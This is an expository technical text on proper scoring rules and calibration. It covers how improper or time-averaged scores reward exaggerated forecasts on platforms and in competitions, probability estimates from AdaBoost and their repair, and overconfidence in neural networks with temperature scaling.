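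Absolute error, |y - q| with y coded as 0 or 1, rewards exaggerated confidence, unlike the Brier score. If the probability that y = 1 is η, a forecaster who reports q has an expected loss of η(1 - q) + (1 - η)q = η + (1 - 2η)q. This is linear in q, so a report of either 0 or 1 always minimizes it. At η = 0.7, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.42, and a report of 1 has an expected loss of 0.30. A forecaster scored by absolute error should therefore claim certainty whenever she thinks an event is even slightly more likely than not. Linear scores of soft targets can also reward exaggeration.

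For scores f between -1 and 1, the link q = (1 + f)/2 turns the hinge loss into 2(1 - q) for a positive label and 2q for a negative one, which is twice the absolute error. Buja and colleagues therefore treat absolute error as a classification loss.

Among losses of the form |y - q|^r, only r = 2 is proper. For r above 1, the best report has odds q/(1 - q) equal to the true odds raised to the power 1/(r - 1). Powers between 1 and 2 therefore reward exaggerated confidence. With r = 1.5, for example, the true odds get squared, and a forecaster who believes 0.7 should report 0.84. Powers above 2 reward understated confidence, so with r = 3 she should report 0.60.

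### What overstatement costs under a proper rule

The honest report has the lowest expected loss under all three proper losses, but models do not always find it, and the losses penalize other reports by different amounts. The regret of a report is its expected loss minus that of the honest report. When the true probability is 0.7, the regrets are as follows.

| Loss | Says 0.5 | Says 0.9 | Says 0.99 |
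|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (Brier) | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.084 |
| Log | 0.082 | 0.154 | 0.778 |
| Exponential | 0.083 | 0.217 | 2.14 |

The scale of each loss is arbitrary, so the useful comparisons are within rows. The reports 0.5 and 0.9 both miss the true probability of 0.7 by 0.2. Their regret is the same under squared error, but the regret for 0.9 is 1.9 times as large as for 0.5 under log loss and 2.6 times as large under exponential loss. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 roughly doubles the regret under squared error, and multiplies it by five under log loss and by ten under exponential loss. A report of exactly 1 has a regret of 0.09 under squared error and an infinite regret under the other two.

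We can also compare the losses, regardless of their scale, by finding the overstated probability that gives the same expected loss as a prediction of 0.5. This probability is 0.90 for squared error, 0.86 for log loss and 0.84 for exponential loss.

Exponential loss penalizes overstatement more than understatement only when the error is measured in probabilities. In raw scores, the penalty is symmetric. If the score misses the best one by d in either direction, the regret is √(η(1 - η)) × (exp(d) + exp(-d) - 2). The asymmetry arises because, near probabilities of 0 and 1, a large change in score produces only a small change in probability.

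Log loss also gives a forecaster no reason to be cautious when she is unsure of the true probability, η. Suppose she thinks η is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8. The expected loss of any fixed report is linear in η, so only the average of her two guesses matters, and her best report is 0.7 under all three losses. Reporting less than 0.7 to be safe would raise her expected loss. The heavier penalty for overstatement affects how much a model loses by being overconfident, but not which probability it should report when unsure.

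The asymmetry almost vanishes for small errors. When the report q is close to the true probability η, the regret is about ½ w(η)(q - η)², where w is the factor that multiplies (q - η) in the slopes above. For log loss at η = 0.7, this gives about 0.00024 for a report of either 0.69 or 0.71.

### A proper loss as a bundle of decisions

Suppose a clinic treats a patient when the estimated probability of disease exceeds a threshold c. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat a sick one incurs a loss of 1 - c. Only the ratio of the two losses affects the decision, so we can scale them to add up to 1. If the true probability of disease is η, the expected loss is c(1 - η) with treatment and (1 - c)η without it. Treatment has the lower expected loss exactly when η is above c, and the wrong choice adds |η - c| to the expected loss.

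If η is 0.7 and the model predicts 0.9, the clinic makes the wrong choice only when its threshold lies between 0.7 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.8, it treats a patient it should not, which raises its average loss by 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5 or 0.95, the error does not change its choice.

Essentially every proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of these yes-or-no costs over all possible thresholds. Buja and colleagues credit the result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966, Savage in 1971 and, in its most general form, Schervish in 1989. In terms of regret, it says that

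regret = the integral of |c - η| w(c) over all thresholds c between η and q.

For the Brier score w is 2 everywhere, and integrating 2(c - 0.7) from 0.7 to 0.9 gives the 0.04 in the table. In general the weights are proportional to 1 for squared error, 1/(q(1 - q)) for log loss and (q(1 - q))^(-3/2) for exponential loss. Relative to the weight at a threshold of one half, they are:

| Threshold | Squared | Log | Exponential |
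|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 25 | 127 |

The table is symmetric, so a threshold of 0.01 has the same weight as one of 0.99. For log loss and exponential loss, thresholds just above any η over one half have more weight than those just below it, so both losses penalize overstatement more than an equal understatement. When the true probability is 0.7 and the model predicts 0.99, thresholds between 0.9 and 0.99 account for about half of the regret under squared error, 80% under log loss and 90% under exponential loss.

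A proper loss does not necessarily penalize overstated confidence more than understated confidence. The weight function q(1 - q), which Buja and colleagues include in a larger family, is greatest at one half. When the true probability is 0.7, it penalizes a prediction of 0.5 about 1.8 times as much as a prediction of 0.9. The 0-1 loss is at the far end of the family, with all its weight at one half. It is not strictly proper, because a strictly proper loss must put some weight on every interval of thresholds.

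Choosing a proper loss therefore amounts to choosing which decisions matter most. If the model can express the true η at every input and has enough data, the choice doesn't affect where training ends up, because reporting η minimizes every strictly proper loss. The choice matters when the model is too simple to be right everywhere. Under log loss, an error of 0.01 near a probability of 0.95 adds as much expected loss as an error of 0.023 near one half, and under exponential loss as much as an error of 0.035. Training will therefore give up accuracy near one half to get probabilities near 0 and 1 right. This is useful to someone who has to act on small risks of disaster, but it wastes accuracy for someone whose only threshold is 0.5.

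Buja and colleagues propose choosing the weights to suit the problem. If a missed case is three times as bad as a false alarm, the relevant threshold is 0.25, and a weight function such as (1 - q)², whose average threshold is also 0.25, puts more emphasis there than log loss does. They expect this to help most with simple models, such as linear ones, and less with flexible models that can come close to η anyway.

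Wu gives a more general version of the link between scores and decisions, which holds for any decision problem with any number of possible actions. If someone chooses the action that is best according to a forecast, their payoff is a proper scoring rule for that forecast, because acting on the true probabilities does at least as well on average as acting on false ones. Conversely, every proper scoring rule is the payoff in some decision problem, since the action can be the choice of which forecast to report.

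Expected loss can also be pictured geometrically, an idea Wu attributes to McCarthy and Savage. For the Brier score, the expected loss of the honest report, plotted against η, is η(1 - η), an arch that peaks at one half. A report q corresponds to the line tangent to the arch at q, whose height at η is the expected loss of reporting q when the true probability is η. Because the arch curves downward, the line lies above it everywhere except at the point of contact. For q = 0.9, the line has height 0.25 at η = 0.7 and the arch has height 0.21, so the regret is the gap of 0.04. The weight w(q) measures how sharply the arch bends at q.

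### The same honesty, different effort

The weights affect both how heavily errors are penalized and how hard a forecaster will work to avoid them. In *Will it Rain Tomorrow?*, Noarov (2020) describes joint work with Neyman and Weinberg on an expert who can simulate tomorrow's weather as often as she likes, at a fixed cost per run. She starts from a probability of one half, updates it after each run, and stops when another run would add less to her expected payment than it costs.

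Every strictly proper rule gets her to report her final estimate honestly, but some rules lead her to better estimates than others. When runs are cheap, she makes about √(p(1 - p)R''(p)/(2c)) of them, where p is the true chance of rain, c is the cost of a run, and R'' is the curvature of her expected payment for an honest report, which is again the weight function. Under the logarithmic rule, p(1 - p)R'' is constant, so she makes about the same number of runs whatever the chance of rain. Under the quadratic rule, the version of the Brier score that pays more for better forecasts, R'' is constant, so she makes about a fifth as many runs at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.5.

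To compare rules fairly, Noarov rescales them so that the minimum expected payment is zero and an expert with nearly free simulations would earn the same average amount under each. If all chances of rain are equally common, a formula for the expert's average error at small costs gives an error about 7% smaller under the logarithmic rule than under the other. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg also found a unique best rule for this purpose, which is neither of the two. The ranking depends on how common each chance of rain is, so it is not a general argument for log loss.

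### Whose honesty a proper rule protects

A proper scoring rule is guaranteed to make honesty the best policy only for a forecaster who faces a given question and wants the best expected score on it. The same idea lies behind attempts to reward language models with proper scores for their stated confidence. But forecasters on public platforms often want something else, and Sempere and Lawsen (2021) work out what happens then in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. They study the rules in force in June 2021 on Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and Metaculus, websites where volunteers put probabilities on world events and earn scores.

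A score can fail to reward honesty, most simply when the forecaster does not care equally about all outcomes. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster from the top 1% of CSET-Foretell on the question of whether the US government would sue a large technology company. A positive resolution would soon earn him many points, but a negative one could come only in about five years, when he probably would no longer care about his score. If he ignores the score he would get from a negative resolution, maximizing his expected score gives him no reason to report his true probability.

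Letting forecasters choose their questions causes a different problem. Suppose a platform ranks people by average Brier score, and a forecaster's average is 0.09. An honest forecast on a question with a true probability of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, so answering it would worsen her average in expectation, even if she knows that 0.7 is exactly right. To protect her average, she should answer only questions with a probability below 0.1 or above 0.9. Any forecast between 0.3 and 0.7 will worsen her average whatever happens. The rule is still proper, since she should answer honestly any question she chooses to answer. But the platform gets no forecasts from her on the uncertain questions, where it may need them most.

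Scoring people relative to the crowd and adding up the scores removes the penalty for answering hard questions, but it rewards forecasts that add no information. Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, and a third copies their average, 0.7. If the event happens, the copier's Brier score is 0.09 and the other two average 0.13. If it does not happen, the scores are 0.49 and 0.53. Lower scores are better, so the copier beats the average by 0.04 either way without knowing anything about the question. Sempere and Lawsen point out that many copied forecasts also make the crowd's average slow to respond to news, since people who copy rarely come back to update.

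### How a time average spoils the Brier score

In both cases, the forecaster had no reason to misstate a probability once she had chosen to work one out. Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell had a more serious flaw, because the way they combined daily Brier scores was itself improper. A forecaster could update her probability every day, and the platform averaged her daily Brier scores over the time the question was open. If the event happened early, the average covered only the days until then.

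Sempere and Lawsen take an event that has a 10% chance of happening two weeks after the question opens, and otherwise will not happen, in which case the question closes after a year. The forecaster says p for the first two weeks and 0 after that. If the event happens, those two weeks are the whole life of the question and her score is (1 - p)². If it does not, they are only 2 weeks out of 52, and her score is (2/52)p². Her expected score is

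0.1(1 - p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p²,

which is lowest at p = 0.74. The honest report of 0.10 has an expected score of 0.081, and the report of 0.74 has one of 0.026. Lower is better, so the exaggeration cuts her expected penalty by about two thirds.

The time average gives the outcome "yes" 26 times the weight of the outcome "no" during those two weeks, so the best report multiplies the true odds by 26. By the same calculation, if an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and no chance afterwards, the best first-day report is about 88%. (The paper gives 99.86% for this case because of an arithmetic error.) The distortion is smaller when the timing is less extreme. If an event has a 60% chance of happening halfway through the question's life and no chance later, the best report is 75%.

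It is harder to say how much this affected real forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen give one example, a question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, where the crowd's early forecasts look too high compared with simple projections. That fits the incentive, but one question cannot rule out ordinary misjudgement. Sempere and Lawsen do not think forecasters deliberately responded to the incentive. People may learn from feedback that bold early forecasts score well, or those who happen to make them may rank highest.

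The flaw could also have affected research on forecasting. The Good Judgment Project won a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, partly by pushing its combined forecasts closer to 0 or 1, which the improper score sometimes rewards. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect on those results was small. Good Judgment Inc told them it already knew of the problem and had raised it during the tournament, but other participants voted against a correction. Its professional forecasters use a platform with a proper scoring rule.

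A simple fix is to weight a question that ends early by the share of its planned life that has passed. In the example, the first two weeks then have a weight of 2/52 under either outcome, and the best report is again 0.10. Metaculus already scored questions this way in 2021, although new users often complained that they earned few points when a question ended early.

### Forecasting to win

A forecaster who wants to finish first has reason to exaggerate, even when every question uses a proper scoring rule and the scores are added up. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with a single event and two forecasters, one who believes its probability is 0.8 and one who believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first scores better only when the event does not happen, so by her own estimate she wins 20% of the time. If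 she reports 0.91 instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which she expects 80% of the time. Exaggerating therefore improves her chance of winning even though it worsens her expected score.

Real competitors reason like this. In 2017 the data-science platform Kaggle ran a contest to predict college basketball games. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries. He then "searched for the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize", as Witkowski and colleagues quote him.

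How much a forecaster gains by distorting her forecasts depends heavily on the number of questions. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with 30 ordinary forecasters and one who knew the exact distribution behind every answer. With five questions, honest forecasts put her in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting her forecast on one question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. They ran 5,000 simulations for each strategy, which leaves a sampling error of about half a percentage point, so the gain is real, though probably a little overstated because these are the best results among many distortions tried. With more than about ten questions, the gain from distorting a single forecast was much smaller.

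A better scoring formula cannot remove the problem entirely. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can make honest reporting strictly better than every alternative. A finite group of forecasters has finitely many possible winners but infinitely many probabilities to report, so some different reports must lead to the same results.

Their remedy is a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each forecaster starts with a chance of 1/n, and the organiser adds 1/n times the difference between that forecaster's score and the average score of the others. The chances add up to 1, and each forecaster's chance rises linearly with her own proper score, so honesty maximises her expected chance. In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, using the quadratic score, the first forecaster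 estimates her chance at 50.5% if she is honest and 49.9% if she says 0.91.

Those figures also show that the remedy awards the prize almost at random when there is only one event. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues prove under mild conditions that no other honest mechanism picks the more accurate forecaster more often. With many events, they run one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches 1 as the number of events grows. This version guarantees honesty only if forecasters regard the events as independent, which is doubtful for, say, a set of questions about one election.

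Exaggerated forecasts can sometimes be useful to the organiser. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Lichtendahl and co-authors that, in one common model of what forecasters know, the simple average of strategically exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones. Averaging honest forecasts tends to produce a result too close to the middle, and exaggeration partly corrects this. An organiser who has honest forecasts can make the correction directly, and Witkowski and colleagues report that methods that do so consistently beat simple averaging in practice.

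## Exponential loss and boosting

Boosting adds up many weak classifiers, each perhaps only slightly better than guessing, to make one accurate classifier. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire designed the best-known boosting algorithm, AdaBoost, as a way of combining votes. *Additive Logistic Regression* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2000) later showed that AdaBoost minimises exponential loss, one weak classifier at a time. Since the best score under that loss is half the log-odds of the label, a boosted score should convert directly into a probability. In practice the converted probabilities are often poor, even when the classifications are very good.

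### How AdaBoost lowers the loss

AdaBoost's score is a weighted sum F(x) = c₁g₁(x) + c₂g₂(x) + ..., in which each weak classifier g outputs +1 or -1. The weak classifiers are usually decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions. The smallest tree, a stump, uses only one question. Each round adds one term to the sum and leaves the earlier terms unchanged.

Suppose an example currently has margin m, so its exponential loss is exp(-m). Adding c g(x) to the score multiplies this loss by exp(-c) if g is right about the example and by exp(c) if g is wrong. The current loss therefore acts as a weight on the example. If err is the share of the total weight on examples that g gets wrong, the new term multiplies the total loss by

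(1 - err) exp(-c) + err exp(c).

For any positive c, this factor is smallest when err is smallest. For a given err, it is smallest at c = ½ ln((1 - err)/err), where it equals 2√(err(1 - err)). Each round of AdaBoost follows from these two facts:

1. Give every example the weight exp(-m) and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
2. Find the weak classifier with the lowest weighted error, err.
3. Add it to the score with the coefficient ½ ln((1 - err)/err).

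Suppose a training set has five points at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with the labels +1, +1, -1, -1 and +1. All margins start at zero, so each point has a weight of 0.2. The stump that predicts +1 below 2.5 and -1 above it is wrong only at x = 5, so its weighted error is 0.2 and its coefficient is ½ ln 4 = 0.69. The four correctly classified points now have a loss of 0.5 each and the misclassified one has a loss of 2, so the average loss falls from 1 to 0.8. After rescaling, the point at x = 5 has half the total weight.

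Friedman and colleagues prove that the latest weak classifier always has a weighted error of exactly 50% under the new weights, so choosing it again immediately would achieve nothing. In the second round, the stump that predicts +1 only above 4.5 ties for the lowest weighted error, at 0.25. In the third, the best choice is to predict +1 everywhere, with a weighted error of 0.17.

| x | Label | Score after round 1 | Weight in round 2 | Score after round 2 | Weight in round 3 | Score after round 3 |
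|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | +1 | 0.69 | 0.125 each | 0.14 | 0.25 each | 0.95 |
| 3, 4 | -1 | -0.69 | 0.125 each | -1.24 | 0.083 each | -0.44 |
| 5 | +1 | -0.69 | 0.5 | -0.14 | 0.333 | 0.66 |

After three rounds, every point has a score with the right sign, although no single stump can classify all five correctly. The average loss is down to 0.52.

### From a boosted score to a probability

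Converting a boosted score to a probability with the ordinary logistic link replaces the true odds with their square root, which makes a perfectly trained model look underconfident. For example, when the true probability η is 0.9, the best score is 1.10. The logistic link converts that score to 0.75, while the exponential link converts it to 0.90.

The correct link depends on how the software scales the score. The version of AdaBoost at the start of Friedman and colleagues' paper leaves out the ½ in the coefficient. This doubles every score without changing any classification, and the ordinary logistic function then gives the right probability.

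Neither link gives a reliable probability if the score is far from its best value. When some combination of the weak classifiers gets every training example right, the training loss has no minimum, because scaling up that combination always lowers it. If the weighted error never exceeds 0.4, each round multiplies the loss by at most 0.98, and after 1,000 rounds on 200 examples every training margin is at least 15. The correct link converts such a margin to a chance of error below one in a trillion, whatever the true η is.

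### Repairing the probabilities

In *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012, first presented in 2005), Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana measured how good boosted probabilities are on eight two-class problems, including land cover, handwritten letters, particle physics and medical data. They boosted stumps for up to 8,192 rounds and full decision trees for up to 2,048, and tested the resulting models on large separate samples.

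Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana started with the share of the weighted vote that goes to +1, which lies between 0 and 1 but is not a probability estimate derived from the loss. In the five-point example, the point at x = 1 has a vote share of 0.73, while the exponential link gives 0.87. On seven of the eight problems, the vote shares of boosted trees stayed away from 0 and 1. On all eight, a plot of the actual frequency of positives against the vote share had an S shape, which means the model was underconfident on the easy cases. They cite an explanation by Schapire and co-authors, that AdaBoost reduces its margin on easy examples to increase it on hard ones.

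They then tried two repairs that learn the conversion from data. Platt scaling, which John Platt devised for support vector machines, fits the S-shaped curve

p = 1/(1 + exp(Af + B))

to the model's outputs f, choosing A and B to minimise log loss. To limit overfitting, it replaces the labels 1 and 0 with slightly softer targets. With 10 positive examples, for instance, the target for a positive is 11/12.

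Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the output rises. It sorts the examples by output and merges neighbouring groups whose average labels are in the wrong order, which gives the non-decreasing step function with the lowest squared error. For the sorted labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, it merges the second and third examples and assigns the probabilities 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

Both methods need examples that boosting did not train on. If boosting has separated the training data perfectly, isotonic regression on the same data returns 0 for every negative and 1 for every positive. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana used three-fold cross-validation, so each third of the data served as the calibration set for a model trained on the other two. The average log loss over the eight problems was as follows.

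| Method | Boosted stumps | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share, no repair | 0.607 | 0.484 |
| Exponential link | 0.469 | 0.560 |
| Boosting on log loss | 0.491 | 0.499 |
| Platt scaling | 0.464 | 0.380 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.466 | 0.381 |

For stumps, the theoretical link works almost as well as the fitted repairs and needs no extra data. For full trees, it is worse than no repair on seven of the eight problems, because the trees can separate the training data and the link then gives probabilities close to 0 or 1. Switching to log loss does not solve this, since boosting on log loss also separates the training data quickly. Platt scaling and isotonic regression reduced the log loss of boosted trees by about 21% and their squared error by about 13%. Platt scaling cut the log loss of boosted trees from 0.39 to 0.15 on the problem of distinguishing letters in the first half of the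 alphabet from those in the second, but only from 0.54 to 0.50 on a census problem.

Even small calibration sets helped. With fewer than about 2,000 calibration examples, Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression because its two-parameter curve overfits less easily than a free-form step function. After calibration by either method, boosted trees gave better probabilities on average than the nine other methods in the comparison, which included random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. Boosting's ranking of the examples therefore contains good information about η, even where the scores are badly scaled.

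### Mislabelled examples

AdaBoost improves by giving more weight to the examples it gets wrong, which also makes it sensitive to wrong labels. An example with margin -3 has about 400 times the weight of one with margin 3. If the label at x = 5 in the five-point example was a clerical error, AdaBoost put half of its weight on that error in the second round and had changed its prediction to match the wrong label by the third.

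Logistic loss limits this effect. Its slope, which determines how strongly an example influences the score, is never more than twice its value at zero, however negative the margin. LogitBoost, Friedman and colleagues' boosting algorithm that minimises logistic loss, therefore looked like a remedy for noisy data. But Long and Servedio (2009) proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that no such change of loss is enough in the worst case.

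Their theorem covers every loss that is convex, never increases with the margin, has a continuous slope that is negative at zero, and approaches zero for large margins. Exponential and logistic loss qualify. Squared error does not, because it rises again, and neither does the hinge loss, because of its kink. For any such loss and any noise rate between 0 and one half, there is a data set of four examples with two properties:

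- some weighted sum of two base classifiers gets all four right, so boosting can learn the data easily when the labels are clean;
- if each label flips independently at the given noise rate, the weighted sum with the lowest expected loss gets two of the four wrong.

The second property also holds if boosting stops early, after any number of rounds. If training instead limits the total size of the coefficients, the error can be arbitrarily close to one half on other data sets. More data cannot help, since the theorem already assumes that the algorithm has access to the exact noisy distribution.

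The construction uses four positive examples and two base classifiers, one returning each of an example's two coordinates. One example is at (1, 0), two are at (γ, -γ) and one is at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small number that depends on the loss and the noise rate. The sign of the first coordinate classifies all four correctly. But with exponential loss, 10% noise and γ = 0.05, the loss is lowest at F = 1.27x₁ + 2.01x₂. The example at (1, 0) then scores 1.27 and the one at (γ, 5γ) scores 0.57, while the two at (γ, -γ) score -0.04 and are misclassified.

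With 10% noise, the best score for every example would be 1.10. Giving the three examples near the origin that score using only the first coordinate would require a coefficient of 22. The example at (1, 0) would then also score 22, and the 10% of its copies with flipped labels would add 0.1 × exp(22), or about 360 million, to the loss. Minimising the loss avoids this by accepting two errors that add much less.

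This is the same weakness of linear predictors that Ben-David and colleagues exploited with points on a line. If the model could choose a separate score for each input, it would give all of them 1.10 and make no errors. Long and Servedio point this out to explain why their theorem does not contradict proofs that boosting approaches the Bayes risk. Those proofs typically assume that weighted sums of the base classifiers can do as well as any function. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, go further and blame the failure entirely on the linear model class, not on the loss or the algorithm. Long and Servedio also cite boosting algorithms that combine base classifiers in a branching structure and provably tolerate random label noise. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of noise tolerance for convex losses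 with weighted votes, but it does not estimate how much noise hurts boosting on ordinary data.

### Does boosting work by estimating probabilities?

Friedman and colleagues' derivation suggests that AdaBoost classifies well because its score approximates half the log-odds of η. Mease and Wyner (2008) objected in *Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting* that AdaBoost's classifications can keep improving while its probability estimates get steadily worse.

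In their main simulation, each example has 20 random inputs between 0 and 1. The more probable label depends on whether the first five add up to more than 2.5, and η is always either 0.1 or 0.9. They trained AdaBoost on 200 examples, using trees with eight leaves. After 1,000 rounds, its error rate on new data was about 25% and still falling. But after ten rounds, the exponential link already gave nearly every new example a probability above 0.99 or below 0.01. In a run they examined in detail, the exponential loss on new data grew exponentially from the start, so a rule that stopped training when this loss began to rise would have stopped after one round.

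Another of Mease and Wyner's simulations had no signal, with η = 0.2 for every input. AdaBoost fitted all 5,000 training labels, including the 20% in the minority, but after 1,000 rounds its error rate on new data was 0.200, the lowest possible. Mease and Wyner suggest that later rounds average out the noise that earlier ones fitted, much as a random forest does by averaging many trees, but they do not offer a theory of how this happens.

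The journal published six replies. Freund and Schapire, who invented AdaBoost, largely agreed with the criticism. They stressed that accurate classification does not require accurate probabilities, and argued that low exponential loss cannot by itself explain AdaBoost's success. If a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its scores by a large enough constant brings its loss close to zero without changing any of its answers. They prefer an explanation based on the margin divided by the sum of the coefficients, which this scaling does not change. That explanation is also incomplete, since Kristin Bennett's reply found that these margins did not predict which trees would do best in one of the simulations without noise.

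In their reply, Friedman and colleagues defended the statistical account by running the algorithm differently. They used stumps and multiplied each new coefficient by 0.1, a technique known as shrinkage. In 20 repetitions of the main simulation, this version at its best had a lower error rate than the larger trees. After 250 rounds, its probabilities were too close to one half, the opposite of the problem Mease and Wyner had found. Mease and Wyner answered that the advantage depends on stopping before about 600 rounds, and that in practice nobody knows the best stopping point in advance.

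Peter Bühlmann and Bin Yu also found that early stopping gave reasonable probabilities, in a simulation where the true log-odds are a sum of terms that each depend on one input. They reported only one run, in which stumps also classified better than larger trees. Mease and Wyner repeated the simulation 100 times and found that the larger trees had the lower average error rate after 1,000 rounds, but they did not dispute the finding about probabilities.

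One of Mease and Wyner's results seemed to count against logistic loss on noisy data, but it reflects the implementation of LogitBoost more than the loss. In their second simulation, which also had 10% noise, LogitBoost's error rate after 1,000 rounds was 6.9 percentage points higher than AdaBoost's. Bennett traced the gap to LogitBoost's step size, which became too large at about round 375, once the training loss was tiny. Until then the two algorithms performed about equally well.

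The two goals can also conflict because of how proper losses weight thresholds. Andreas Buja and Werner Stuetzle point out in their reply that exponential loss puts great weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. A model tuned for low exponential loss on new data therefore compromises between many decisions and need not be the best at a threshold of one half. Buja and Stuetzle expect someone who wants good probabilities to accept some extra classification errors.

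By the end of the exchange, both sides accepted that AdaBoost's probabilities can be badly overconfident if nothing restrains its scores. They still disagreed about whether the statistical account explains AdaBoost's accuracy. In the simulations, good classification did not require good probabilities, which supports Mease and Wyner. But they go too far in their rejoinder when they claim that random forests or even logistic regression usually estimate probabilities better than boosting. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found the reverse after recalibrating boosted trees on held-out data. In 2007, Mease, Wyner and Buja had proposed another way to get probabilities from AdaBoost, without using the link. They train a separate classifier for each of a range of thresholds and estimate η from the thresholds at which the predicted class changes.

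## Log-likelihood and overconfident neural networks

Log loss is the usual training loss for neural network classifiers, including language models, which choose the next token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed vocabulary. It is strictly proper, so a model that minimised its expected value would give the true probability at every input. Yet many networks trained on log loss are far more confident than they are accurate. The guarantee applies to the expected loss over all possible examples, but training minimises the average loss over a finite sample of hard labels.

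### Why scores keep growing after the errors are gone

Suppose η is 0.7 at every input and a training set has 1,000 different inputs with one label each. If the model can give each input its own score, the training loss is lowest at q = 1 for inputs labelled +1 and q = 0 for inputs labelled -1, rather than at q = 0.7. Log loss is still proper, but the frequency of +1 at each input in the training set is either 0 or 1. If every input appeared hundreds of times, with a new label drawn each time, the q that minimises the loss would be close to 0.7.

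No finite score gives a probability of exactly 1, so the training loss can always fall further. The slope of the logistic loss at margin m is -1/(1 + exp(m)), which shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. In the simplest case, gradient descent adjusts the margin of a single example directly, in very small steps starting from zero. After training time t, the margin satisfies m + exp(m) = t + 1. The prediction is correct from the first step, and later training only raises the confidence, which is 0.90 at t = 10, 0.99 at t = 100 and 0.999 at t = 1,000.

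The same thing happens in a linear model if the training data are separable, meaning some set of weights classifies every example correctly. As in boosting, the training loss then has no minimum, because scaling those weights up always lowers it. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2018 proof by Soudry and colleagues that gradient descent then makes the weights grow without limit. The predicted probabilities become almost a step function, close to 0 on one side of the boundary and close to 1 on the other.

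This does no harm if the labels are certain. But if η is 0.7 at a new input, the expected log loss is 0.61 for a prediction of 0.7, 1.39 for 0.99 and 2.07 for 0.999. Continued training can therefore raise the log loss on new data without changing the error rate.

### Overconfident image classifiers and temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found this pattern in the networks in use in 2017. They tested convolutional networks on six image datasets and smaller text models on four document tasks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour pictures in 100 classes, a 110-layer ResNet got 27.8% of the 10,000 test pictures wrong and had an ECE of 16.5%. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, got 44.9% wrong but had an ECE of only 4.9%.

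They also followed a 110-layer ResNet through training. Its test error and test log loss both dropped at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the learning rate fell. The log loss then rose for some time while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so the network's probability estimates were getting worse even as it classified more accurately. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident.

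ECE was higher in deeper and wider networks. It was also higher in networks that used batch normalisation, a technique that speeds up training, and in those with little weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The weight decay result fits the account of growing scores, since the penalty limits how far scores can grow, though Guo and colleagues do not claim that any of these factors causes overconfidence. Calibration kept improving as weight decay increased well past the amount that gave the best accuracy, so someone who tunes a network for accuracy alone will probably choose too little for good calibration.

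Temperature scaling, a version of Platt scaling with a single parameter, was the repair that worked best for them. It divides all of a trained network's raw scores by one number T, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. T is the value that minimises log loss on held-out validation data. For example, if a two-class network gives a score of 5 at every input and is right 70% of the time, T = 5.9 lowers the score to 0.85 and the confidence from 0.99 to 0.70. Dividing every score by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so the network's answers and error rate stay the same.

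| Data | Network | Test error | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 27.8% | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 44.9% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ResNet, 110 layers | 6.2% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | DenseNet, 161 layers | 22.6% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| 20 News (articles by topic) | Averaging network, 3 layers | 20.1% | 8.0% | 4.1% |
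| Reuters (articles by topic) | Averaging network, 3 layers | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

More flexible repairs often did worse. Matrix scaling, which lets every class's new score depend on all the old ones, has about 10,000 parameters for 100 classes. It overfitted the 5,000 validation images and raised the ECE of the CIFAR-100 ResNet to 25.5%. Histogram binning lowered that network's ECE to 2.7% but changed many of its answers, raising its error rate from 27.8% to 34.8%. Scaling the scores by a single number worked well, which suggests that the networks' main fault was that their scores were too large overall.

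Temperature scaling assumes that the validation data resemble the data the network will be used on. Bai and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Kumar and co-authors that found temperature-scaled models are less well calibrated than reported.

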